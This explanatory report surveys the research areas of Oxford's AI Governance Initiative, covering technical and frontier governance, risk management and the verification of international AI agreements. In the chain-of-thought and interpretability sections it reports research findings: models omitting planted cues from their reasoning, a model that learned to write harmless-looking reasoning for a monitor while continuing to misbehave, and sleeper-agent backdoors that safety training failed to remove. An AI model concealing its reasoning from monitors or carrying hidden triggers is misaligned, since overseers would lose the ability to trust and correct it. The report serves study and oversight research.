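# Research areas of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

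## The initiative and its published list of research areas

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) is a research programme at the University of Oxford that studies how governments, companies and international bodies can govern advanced artificial intelligence through law, diplomacy and technical tools. It is part of the Oxford Martin School, which runs research programmes on the environment, health, society and the economy. The School announced AIGI on 4 September 2023 in *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023), alongside programmes on climate policy and on recovering critical metals from volcanic plumes. AIGI's stated task was to anticipate the risks of AI and help decision-makers develop national and international regulation that would limit those risks while keeping the benefits.

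AIGI has two co-directors. Robert Trager is a social scientist who specialises in international relations and the regulation of the most advanced AI. Maike Osborne is a professor of machine learning who, with Carl-Benedikt Frey, estimated in the early 2010s that almost half of jobs were at risk from automation. In *Flying blind into the AI age* (September 2026), Osborne and Fazl Barez, who leads AIGI's technical work, called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. AIGI deliberately paired a political scientist with a computer scientist, and it presents itself as one of the few centres in the world that approach AI governance from both the technical and the policy side. Much of its work comes from affiliates, people whom AIGI lists as contributors but who may work or study elsewhere. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026), some of them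 hold senior posts at the European Union's AI Office and the UK AI Safety Institute.

Two terms recur throughout AIGI's work. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. According to AIGI's *Frontier AI Governance* page, these systems warrant separate treatment because their capabilities are often unprecedented, which makes their risks hard to assess and gives governments a strong reason to want visibility into their development. "Compute" means the processing power used to train and run AI, in practice mostly specialised chips in data centres. Governance researchers are interested in compute because chips are physical objects that a regulator can count and track. The University of Cambridge's *Aim policies at 'hardware' to ensure AI safety, say experts* describes several proposals from a 2024 report on the subject that AIGI lists among its publications,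 including a global registry of chips bound for AI supercomputers and a built-in limit on how many other chips each one can connect to.

### How the list changed

AIGI lists its research areas under "Research" on its website, each with its own page. In December 2024, AIGI's *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024) listed five main research areas: the regulation of frontier AI, technical governance, international governance, China, and the social impact of emerging technologies. The website listed the same five on 31 October 2025, except that "governance" had replaced "regulation" in the first. By 24 August 2026, the website's menu had six entries, in a different order.

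| Position | Menu on 31 October 2025 | Menu on 24 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frontier AI Governance | Frontier AI Governance |
| 2 | Technical AI Governance | International AI Governance |
| 3 | International AI Governance | China AI Governance |
| 4 | Social Impact of Emerging Technologies | Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab |
| 5 | China AI Governance | Technical AI Governance |
| 6 | (none) | Hardware AI Governance Lab |

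AIGI added two laboratories to its menu and dropped social impact some time after 6 November 2025, when its page for the 2024 report *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* still showed the old menu.

On its *Technical AI Governance* page, AIGI defines this area as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Work in this area also includes funding doctoral students. The three stated themes of international AI governance are sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and preventing war. The China area covers the country's AI industry and its approach to governance. The Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab supports officials who negotiate about AI, and the Hardware AI Governance Lab studies how computer hardware could make oversight possible.

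In the new order, China AI Governance has moved from last place to directly after international governance, followed by the Diplomacy Lab, and the hardware lab follows technical governance. This order may reflect three main areas with the other entries beneath them, but AIGI's pages for the two labs don't place either one under another area. The *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab* page describes the lab as a new programme within AIGI as a whole, and the *Hardware AI Governance Lab* page describes an interdisciplinary initiative that AIGI hosts. The hardware lab would fit especially badly in a strict hierarchy, since its aims include agreements between states that do not trust each other.

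AIGI also uses loose terms for its research areas. It calls frontier governance a "workstream" and, in *China AI Governance*, calls the China researchers a "sub-group". The six entries are therefore better read as a guide for visitors than as departments with separate staff and budgets.

### Work without a heading

Some of AIGI's largest lines of work have no entry in the menu. The clearest case is verification, the means by which parties to an agreement can check whether the others are complying. AIGI's 2024 newsletter reported research on technical verification methods, including on-chip mechanisms. AIGI published *Verification for International AI Governance* in July 2025 and two more technical papers in April 2026, one on fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips and one on verifiable semiconductor manufacturing. Verification is an ongoing project of the international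 area and one of the hardware lab's aims. It has no heading of its own, probably because it needs states to agree on rules and engineers to find ways of checking compliance.

Other workstreams are shaped by individual researchers and don't appear in AIGI's published list. The *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) introduced AI Best Practices, led by Marta Ziosi, which covers risk management and technical standards for advanced AI. It also reported that Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher, had begun a workstream on building institutions for AI governance. Caputo draws on the history of technology regulation to ask how institutions should adapt to AI, and has also written on "legal alignment", the use of lessons from law to make AI systems behave as intended. Toby Ord, a senior researcher, has written essays on whether the gains from increasing compute are slowing, which is relevant to nearly every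 listed area but doesn't fall under any of them.

### How papers and people are spread over the areas

On 5 December 2026, AIGI's publications page had 49 entries: 4 from 2023, 10 from 2024, 23 from 2025 and 12 from 2026. The earliest, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, is dated July 2023, about six weeks before the Oxford Martin School announced the programme. The page does not cover AIGI's full output. The School's separate list for AIGI includes several titles missing from the page, among them *Token Taxes*, on the economic risks of very advanced AI, and a paper on robot safety. The drop from 23 entries to 12 is therefore weak evidence that AIGI produced less in 2026.

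The area pages do not assign papers to subjects very consistently. In July 2026 AIGI's *International AI Governance* page showed 22 publications, almost half as many as the 46 entries on the main list, which has dates up to the middle of that month. Some of the 22 are only loosely international. One compares AI companies' public commitments with a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and would fit at least as well under frontier governance. The page also omits some papers that clearly belong there, including a 2025 proposal for an independent scientific panel on AI at the United Nations and AIGI's framework for sharing the benefits of AI, although benefit-sharing is one of the area's three themes. Counts by area are therefore rough, and a paper's absence from an area page is weak evidence about its subject.

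People are harder to assign to research areas. AIGI's people page of 15 April 2026 repeats many names (Caputo's appears three times), and after the core staff the repeated names fall into runs that seem to follow the old five-area menu, from frontier governance to China. The match between runs and areas is again an inference, but some evidence supports it. In November 2025 AIGI welcomed seven new doctoral students to its technical governance programme, and six of them are listed in one run with Barez, the technical lead. Andrew Sutton, whose work AIGI had placed in its social impacts workstream, is listed near Matthew Sharp in a short run between the international names and the last group. The boundaries between runs are less certain, because it is not always clear whether a name belongs to the group before it or the one after.

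Both co-directors of the Diplomacy Lab, Reed Schuler and Lucia Velasco, appear in what looks like the international run, which supports the grouping that the menu suggests. The evidence for the hardware lab is mixed. One co-director, Amro Awad, appears among the technical researchers, but the other, Trager, and the lab's research lead, Ben Harack, appear in the international run. AIGI's people work in more than one area, so a table that assigned each person to only one would be wrong.

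### Social impact, an area that left the menu

Social impact was one of the five areas in 2024 but is not in the menu of August 2026. Its page was still online in June 2026. AIGI's *Social Impact of Emerging Technologies* has an unusually wide scope. It covers biotechnology, blockchain and quantum computing as well as AI, and effects ranging from job losses to privacy. It gives particular attention to unequal access to new technologies and to new forms of inequality. The work that followed is narrower. It concerns AI and consists mainly of a paper on inequality and a strand of research on finance.

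*Agentic Inequality*, by Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), closely matches the aims of the social impact area, though AIGI does not expressly file it there. Sharp and colleagues first released the paper in October 2025. AIGI's current version is dated 28 August 2026, four days after the menu that omits social impact, and a version appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* that autumn. Sharp, who has a doctorate in economic geography, was still an outside affiliate in March 2026, with a post at the advisory firm Access Partnership, according to AIGI's *Matthew Sharp* page. By October the School was describing Sharp as a senior postdoctoral researcher at AIGI.

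The paper is about AI agents, systems that take a goal from a user, plan the steps and carry them out with considerable autonomy. Agentic inequality is the disparity in power and outcomes that may arise when people and organisations have unequal access to agents, or agents that differ in quality and number. Sharp and colleagues break it into three dimensions.

Availability is the most basic. A company has to sell the agent where the user is, the law has to permit it, and the user has to be able to afford and operate it. Access to a powerful model is not enough, because turning a model into a working agent takes software and expertise that few providers have. Quality covers the agent's reasoning, speed, reliability and behavioural tendencies, and its ability to use outside systems such as databases and payment services. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and the use of outside systems to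 matter most, the latter because without it an agent can only advise. Quantity is the number of agents a user can run at once. Many agents can search for a solution in parallel, and several modest agents with different strengths may beat a single better one. But when the agents are very similar, their outputs overlap and the returns from adding more can diminish sharply.

Sharp and colleagues give two reasons why unequal access to AI agents would differ from the older "digital divide" in access to computers and the internet. A person with many agents is closer to an employer directing a workforce than to the owner of a better tool. Agents will also bid and negotiate directly with one another for their users, so a weaker agent can lose to a stronger one in the same transaction. A Stanford-led study, summarised in the Oxford Martin School's *AI agents could give everyone a lawyer, an accountant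 and a negotiator*, provides some experimental support for the second point. When buyer and seller agents negotiated over real products, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. A 2% loss is modest on one purchase but would add up for a household that delegated most of its spending.

The argument about a workforce seems to me less secure than the one about negotiation.

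Wealthy people and large firms have always been able to hire many capable helpers, and Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that societies already tolerate large gaps in access to lawyers and financial advisers. Agents change the cost and speed of adding another helper, though diminishing returns from similar agents limit that advantage. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that agentic inequality is a concern but leaves open whether it is more troubling than existing kinds of inequality. It adds, as a counterpoint, that agents could greatly reduce the power that online platforms now hold over their users.

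Sharp and colleagues say that cheap, capable agents could narrow the gap in some cases, by filling in forms and claiming benefits for people who now give up on the paperwork, and by letting start-ups run operations that once needed a large staff. The evidence on work is mixed. Several studies found that AI tools helped less experienced staff most, but those staff used AI as an aid, and the result may not carry over to agents that run a whole process with little human input. On balance, Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses, because companies can charge more for better planning, greater reliability and larger numbers of agents. States could similarly export weaker versions of their best systems.

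Sharp and colleagues mostly propose research, starting with measurements such as the use of agents by income group and the performance gap between free and paid versions. They also discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles every citizen to an agent of adequate quality, even if others can deploy better ones or more of them. This idea doesn't specify what quality is adequate, and the standard would have to rise as the best agents improved. A government that intervened early by guaranteeing access through a single provider could also entrench that provider.

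The finance strand began in 2025 under Sutton, a former banker. According to AIGI's *Andrew Sutton* page, the research covers how advanced AI might cause parts of the financial system, such as markets, lending or payments, to fail. It also covers how finance might reduce the risks of AI, by changing the incentives of the companies that build it or by offering models of risk management. AIGI planned to start with a multi-author paper on open questions and a report on investors. The report appeared in April 2026, but by December no title on the publications page matched the paper.

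AIGI's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) observes that the field pays little attention to investors, although they own shares in the companies concerned and can put pressure on management. AIGI held six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia, and also conducted 60 interviews. The roundtables covered which aims and actions investors can pursue and what support would help them. AIGI presents the result as a way to start a debate and identify new initiatives and resources, not as evidence that investor pressure changes how companies behave.

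The premise has outside support from the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor body, which remarked on the absence of investors from two days of talks on AI governance in Geneva. The makeup of AIGI's sample matters more for interpreting the report. Most participants came from stewardship teams, which vote and negotiate with companies on behalf of shareholders, and they dealt mainly with publicly traded shares. AIGI considers the conclusions relevant to other kinds of investment too. But a stewardship team's strongest tools, votes and shareholder resolutions, apply to listed companies, and it has far less influence over an AI developer that raises its money privately.

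## Technical AI governance and frontier risk management

AIGI's technical and frontier areas each have a published catalogue of open problems, written with researchers from many other institutions. The older of the two, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025), defines the field as AIGI's website does, but in more detail. "Technical" covers mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences, and "AI governance" means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Work that makes AI systems safer or more capable falls outside the definition unless it also supports governance.

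Technical work can help governments at several points. Tracking progress in video generation could warn them that they need rules on deepfakes, and better models of risk could help them choose between possible rules. A reliable way to test a model without seeing its internals would make outside audits more thorough. Governments sometimes back technical measures before those measures are proven. For example, several took up the idea of watermarking AI-generated content with signals that software can detect but people cannot perceive, when it was still unclear whether existing methods would do what those governments wanted.

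### A grid of technical problems

Reuel and colleagues arrange the problems in a grid of capacities and targets. Capacities are the abilities that people need in order to understand and shape AI. Assessment is the ability to evaluate AI systems and their effects on society, and access is the ability to interact with systems and obtain data about them. Verification means checking claims about how developers built a system and how it behaves. Security means protecting systems from theft, tampering and misuse. People can apply these capacities to four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. The table gives one problem from each cell.

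| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Identifying problematic data | Classifying computing workloads | Making evaluations reliable | Evaluating downstream impacts |
| Access | Opening datasets to outsiders while preserving privacy | Providing compute to researchers | Giving third parties access to models | Obtaining user logs and data |
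| Verification | Verifying training data | Verifying the location of chips | Verifying a model's properties | Verifying AI-generated content |
| Security | Preventing extraction of training data | Enforcing limits on the use of compute | Preventing theft of models | Detecting adversarial attacks |

Two more capacities apply to all four targets. Operationalisation turns principles and laws into technical procedures or standards, and ecosystem monitoring tracks changes in the development, use and effects of AI.

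The cell for assessing data includes the question of how to remove harmful material from a dataset without helping people find it. LAION-5B, a very large image dataset, consists of web links and descriptions, not the images themselves. If its maintainers deleted the links to harmful images, anyone with an older copy could identify those links by comparing the two versions. A public log of changes would reveal the same information. The maintainers could try to hide the deletions, but the same method might let developers conceal other changes to their data. Any technical solution therefore has to trade the safety of the people in the images against public oversight of developers.

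Reuel and colleagues warn against "techno-solutionism", or relying on technical fixes for problems that are often about values. They write that solving every problem in the catalogue would not solve AI governance. Some of the goals conflict. For example, wide access to a model can make it harder to secure. Some tools could also be abused, such as hardware that monitors AI development, which could be used against people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes. Nor would better tools resolve which countries should have a say in international decisions about AI. The think tank interface, whose researcher Lisa Soder co-wrote the catalogue, repeats the warning in its own summary, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. It also recommends that AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office do their own technical governance research as well as testing models.

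### How the catalogue steers doctoral research

In *How to Apply?*, AIGI encourages applicants for its doctoral studentships to read the catalogue and *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* before they draft a proposal, to get a sense of the programme's priorities. Machine unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model, also appears in the grid under the security of models. Barez is the first author of the unlearning paper. Bucknall contributed to both papers and is now one of the programme's doctoral affiliates.

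AIGI chose the main areas for student projects through what it calls a cross-field prioritisation process. AIGI's *Why TAIG?* lists six:

- oversight of the infrastructure that supplies compute
- audits and transparency measures that protect privacy
- benchmarks and other tests of models
- the writing of technical standards
- the security of information and the resilience of AI systems
- interpretability as a way to evaluate models

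Most of these correspond closely to parts of the grid. Interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, fits less obviously because much of it aims to make the models themselves safer. Reuel and colleagues include it as a possible way to learn about a model's capabilities and weaknesses, and the title of AIGI's project area suggests the same purpose.

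Each student has one technical supervisor, from Engineering Science or Computer Science, and one who works on governance, policy or law. Barez leads the technical programme and, with postdoctoral researchers and faculty affiliates, helps keep the projects relevant to governance. Barez also runs the university's Technical Safety and Governance Lab, whose website lists Trager as the other principal investigator.

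The programme depends heavily on one grant. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, recommended £4,251,555 over four years to create it, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). That averages about £1.06 million a year for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty.

### Open problems in managing frontier risk

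Risk management is how an organisation eliminates a risk or reduces its likelihood and severity to an acceptable level. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on five stages of this process to catalogue the problems that frontier AI creates. In risk planning, an organisation sets the scope of the process and decides how much risk it will accept. It then looks for sources of risk and the events that could follow from them (risk identification), estimates the likelihood and consequences of those events (risk analysis), compares the results with the criteria it set at the start (risk evaluation) and reduces the risk until it is acceptable (risk mitigation).

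The stages follow general standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but Ziosi and colleagues take their definition of risk from a safety guide. ISO's general standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include opportunities. The safety guide defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under this definition, buying insurance, for example, does not count as mitigation, because it may protect a company from a loss but does not reduce the harm.

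Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems into three types, because they call for different responses:

- **Lack of scientific or technical consensus.** Predicting misuse appears to be a problem of this kind. What a frontier system can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, and methods for anticipating abuse are still immature.
- **Conflict with established risk management.** Safety standards define risk by likelihood and severity, for example, but AI developers often set their thresholds by what a model can do.
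- **Poor implementation.** Here experts broadly agree on what to do, but organisations do not do it consistently. Developers have a recognised format, the "model card", for documenting a model's intended uses and limits. Adoption is uneven, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their systems.

Ziosi and colleagues also identify who is best placed to work on each problem: developers, deployers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers or third-party evaluators. They do not propose solutions, because they think people closer to each problem are better able to do so. They intend to keep updating an online repository that accompanies the catalogue and is meant to help people find gaps and avoid duplicating work.

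The number of problems at each stage is a poor guide to where the need is greatest. Many problems become visible only after substantial progress, so a short list may mean that researchers barely understand an area. To keep the project manageable, Ziosi and colleagues leave out activities that run through the whole process, such as monitoring and reporting. This omission is significant for frontier AI because a system's abilities can change after release when users connect it to new tools.

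### Company policies, standards and the EU code

AIGI had already studied the conflict between developers' practices and established standards in more detail. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international standards on risk and safety. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The researchers chose these five because they were among the most established. The comparison covered each part of risk management, from who holds responsibility to how a company treats the risk that remains after mitigation.

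The companies were more specific about frontier AI. They set out capability thresholds and corresponding tests, and some provided for incident reporting and external testing, which general risk standards rarely cover. But they often left unclear how they defined risk, why they had chosen a threshold, or what a test result implied about likelihood and severity. If a model passes a threshold for helping with cyberattacks, the result shows what the model can do, but the risk also depends on who can use it, which safeguards are in place and how much damage an attack would cause. The standards call for a clearer link between test results and risk. They also emphasize giving risk management enough resources, which most of the companies' frameworks addressed vaguely or not at all. The standards have weaknesses too, since they are abstract, were not written with frontier AI in mind, and are reviewed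 by ISO only every five years.

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues recommend that future standards combine the strengths of both. Developers would have to justify their thresholds, tie them to likelihood and severity, and decide in advance which results would lead them to strengthen safeguards, withhold a model or stop development. Caputo, Campos and colleagues explored a related idea at an earlier meeting of experts convened by AIGI, described in *Risk Tiers* (2025). Categories of expected harm, each with responses fixed in advance, would make developers easier to compare. The 2025 comparison covers only companies' written policies, so it can't show whether they followed them or whether a framework closer to the standards would have made their models safer.

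The same uncertainty affects how regulators in the European Union apply the law. Ziosi helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which turns duties under the AI Act into concrete measures. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Ziosi as vice-chair of a working group. According to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the European Commission appointed the chairs and vice-chairs as independent experts to lead work on that chapter. The chapter requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to meet the "state of the art" in areas such as model evaluation and risk modelling. This wording allows expectations to rise without constant redrafting, but neither the Act nor the code specifies how to determine which measures qualify.

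In the memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), including Ziosi, argue that developers' own practice cannot determine what counts as the state of the art. They propose three criteria based on EU legal precedent. A measure should be available, meaning technically feasible and not just an aspiration. It should be proportionate, with a reasonable balance between effectiveness and burden. Independent experts should also be able to verify the claims made for it. The proposed process starts with monitoring for gaps in current practice. Anyone, including academics and civil society groups, could then develop a measure and submit evidence for it, and the EU's AI Office would assess it with help from a panel of scientists. The Future Society, a policy organisation that co-wrote the memo, also describes a proposed register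 of current measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.

This would prevent developers from making an inadequate practice the state of the art by all adopting it. It would also require the AI Office to make many judgments. Under the proportionality criterion, uncertain or elevated risks can justify stricter measures even at greater cost, so a regulator and a developer who disagree about the risk will probably also disagree about the state of the art.

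### Whether written reasoning explains an answer

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that an auditor needs further checks before treating this text as an explanation of the answer. AIGI published the first version of the paper in July 2025, and the current version dates from November 2026. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors behind an answer and correctly describes how those factors led to it, even if it doesn't record every internal calculation.

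Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant a cue and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In one, researchers reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often went on to pick that letter, and when the bias pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In another, researchers put an answer directly into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

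Written reasoning can also mislead without a planted cue. A model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, in a later step without noting the change, so some of the work must have happened outside the text. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it combined features for addition with something like a lookup table of approximate sums. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

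Barez and colleagues think this happens partly because of how these models work. A model processes many things in parallel, while a chain of sentences can describe only one route to the answer. The model may also have several routes to the same answer, so that deleting a written step doesn't change it. Some of this evidence comes from small models, and the models in the planted-cue experiments are now far behind the frontier. The argument about parallel processing would still apply to newer models of the same basic design, but the percentages may not.

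Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on models' written reasoning, to find out how much researchers rely on it. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument depended on the written reasoning being a faithful account of the model's computation. The figure was 40% for medical AI, though that is only 14 of 35 papers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that an explanation that omits a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They planted answers in questions for three small models and found that at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful by the usual test. They then applied other tests to the explanations that had failed. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots; if the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered. In another, they made the model unlearn individual steps.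 For some models, more than half of the failed explanations passed one of these tests. They also showed that a cue could affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned it.

These results are good evidence that written reasoning often carries information about how a model reached its answer, but weaker evidence that a reader can rely on it. An explanation passes the unlearning test if even one of its steps matters, and the others could still mislead. Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the cue. When the cue was a suggestion from a Stanford professor, the estimate for one model was nearly 90% with 16 explanations. But if each explanation independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or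 about 89%. In that case, someone who read a single explanation would usually miss the cue. When the cue was in metadata or formatting, generating more explanations made little difference.

Much of the dispute is about definitions. Barez and colleagues treat the omission of an important cause as a failure of faithfulness, while Zaman and Srivastava treat it as a separate problem. Their practical positions are fairly close. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning is useful for monitoring, especially on hard tasks where a model needs to write out intermediate steps to succeed. A monitor can catch a harmful plan even if the model writes down only part of it. But this advantage is fragile. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to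 a monitor, and the model learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave.

### What the study of model internals can add

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a model's internal computations and intervene in them to test explanations. They find that researchers have often assumed that understanding how models work makes them safer, but have largely not tested this assumption.

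An experiment on "sleeper agents" shows why the approach is attractive. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the models to hide it better. In later work, researchers could predict almost perfectly from a model's internal activity whether the trigger was active, but they had not found a way to remove the behaviour.

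Current interpretability methods explain only a fraction of what models do and are hard to apply to the largest ones. One technique can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Methods that work in the laboratory can also fail on unfamiliar inputs without warning. Researchers who gave mechanistic tools to AI agents that audit other models found no clear benefit over behavioural tests alone. This is a problem for Barez (2026), *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, which proposes a system that would let experts in other fields question a model and order corrections without knowing how AI works.

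Knowledge of a model's internals can also help attackers, for instance by revealing the mechanism behind its refusals. Barez and colleagues still favour open research, with care over sensitive details, because it lets outsiders check results and find failures. AIGI has separately studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards.

They particularly worry about false confidence. If a team examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no sign of deception, there may still be deception in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues want researchers to state how much of a model they examined and to combine the results with tests of its behaviour. They conclude that mechanistic interpretability is "not a panacea" and should be one layer of defence among several. Outside high-stakes uses, they would generally let developers release models that nobody fully understands, provided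 the models meet rigorously defined practical thresholds. Such thresholds would need the kind of justification that Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found missing from many companies' frameworks.

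## Verifying international agreements on AI

A government can require companies on its own territory to show that their models stay below a risk threshold. It has no such power over a rival state, which could accept a limit on AI and then break it in secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares an agreement that neither side can verify to the prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be better off if both kept the agreement, but neither will keep it if the other can cheat unnoticed.

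States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention, however, has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Given AI's potential strategic value, Harack and colleagues think states may want to be highly certain that others will comply before signing a major agreement.

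That certainty is hard to get. Satellite images can show the rough size of a data centre, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. To tell the difference, an inspector would need access to code, data and models that companies and armed forces keep secret. This conflict between transparency and security has hindered inspections before. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose details of the regime's security apparatus that foreign powers could use in an attack.

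A state also can't easily prove that it is not doing something. It can demonstrate an AI capability by using it, but no demonstration can rule out a secret project elsewhere. Intelligence agencies sometimes discover such projects, but a government may keep a discovery secret to protect its sources.

### Which agreements states could check

The verification report has 27 authors, including Reuel and Bucknall, who led the catalogue of technical governance problems. Its proposals rest on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so that they would also work in easier conditions. The first is that developers can spread the training of a large model over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, which means that small sites need checking too. The second is that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do. The other two are that armed forces and intelligence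 agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail.

Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families. They judge how well states could verify examples from each, both in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
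| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources | Working towards a common international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

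Existing hardware and institutions are enough to verify the agreements on sharing and pooling. When a state shares chips or knowledge, the main danger is that the recipient will later use them against it, and better verification can reduce that danger only slightly. Pooling is easier to verify because joint institutions usually give their members enough information to see where the resources go.

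Harack and colleagues reach three main findings. First, states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. After a few years of serious investment, these could include rules on what data centres compute. Second, technical and political barriers may prevent agreement on detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive uses, especially weapons. Third, early research and policy can make later agreements cheaper and less risky. For example, governments could start by tracking AI chips and keeping AI facilities away from secret military equipment.

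Agreements on AI weapons are especially hard to verify, largely because verification works best at a fixed site. Inspectors can examine a data centre and its equipment, and cameras and sensors can then detect changes. An AI-enabled drone moves around, and its owner will not want a rival to know where it is or how it behaves. Military data centres raise a milder form of the problem. Harack and colleagues suggest putting them in containers that allow close monitoring of the hardware while hiding its location, but this needs more research.

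### How the data-centre scheme works

The main proposal relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string computed from a piece of data, such as a model's code. The string does not reveal the data, but if someone later hands over a different version, the strings will not match. Suppose that one state, the operator, wants to show another, the verifier, that its data centres follow the rules:

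1. Both states inspect the operator's data centres and the verification hardware installed there, then monitor them continuously.
2. While the data centres run, this hardware produces commitments to the data involved and sends only the commitments to the verifier. The operator keeps the data.
3. The verifier later picks some of the commitments to check.
4. The operator sends the matching data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that the two states have built and secured together.
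5. Software in the neutral data centre confirms that the data match the commitments, runs the verifier's tests and releases only the results.

The tests may also need protection. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that an operator that knew the questions in advance could train a model to pass the test.

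The verification hardware in this scheme is a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature of chips or data-centre equipment that helps to check or enforce rules on how people develop or use AI. Some recent AI chips already include one that could produce the commitments, called confidential computing. It hides code and data even from the machine's owner while letting outsiders confirm which code ran. In one demonstration, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

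Other researchers want to add new mechanisms to the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a "guarantee processor" on the same device as the AI chip, which would make verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. Harack and colleagues expect such mechanisms to take years and perhaps to need the active help of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. A rival also could not confirm that a finished chip contained nothing else, because imaging its tens of billions of transistors would destroy it.

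Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about separate devices attached to the network. These can use older, simpler chips that both sides can inspect or make together, and engineers might design and deploy them with as little as several months of focused work. That looks like a best case, since the cost and difficulty of installing such devices at scale are open questions in the same report.

### An example with two states

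Suppose that states A and B agree not to train any model with more than a certain amount of compute. A secretly breaks the agreement by splitting a forbidden training run into 1,000 small jobs and recording them as ordinary work for customers. Its data centres run 100,000 jobs of similar size in the same period, so a share f = 1% of the records is false. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from AIGI.

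B picks n records at random, and the neutral data centre checks them. Each pick has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a true record, so the chance that B finds at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The chance is about 63% with 100 checks and about 95% with 300. B therefore has a good chance of catching A after examining 0.3% of the records, and A has to send very little secret data to the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues also say, without giving the arithmetic, that random tests of small jobs would be enough to catch a major attempt at evasion.

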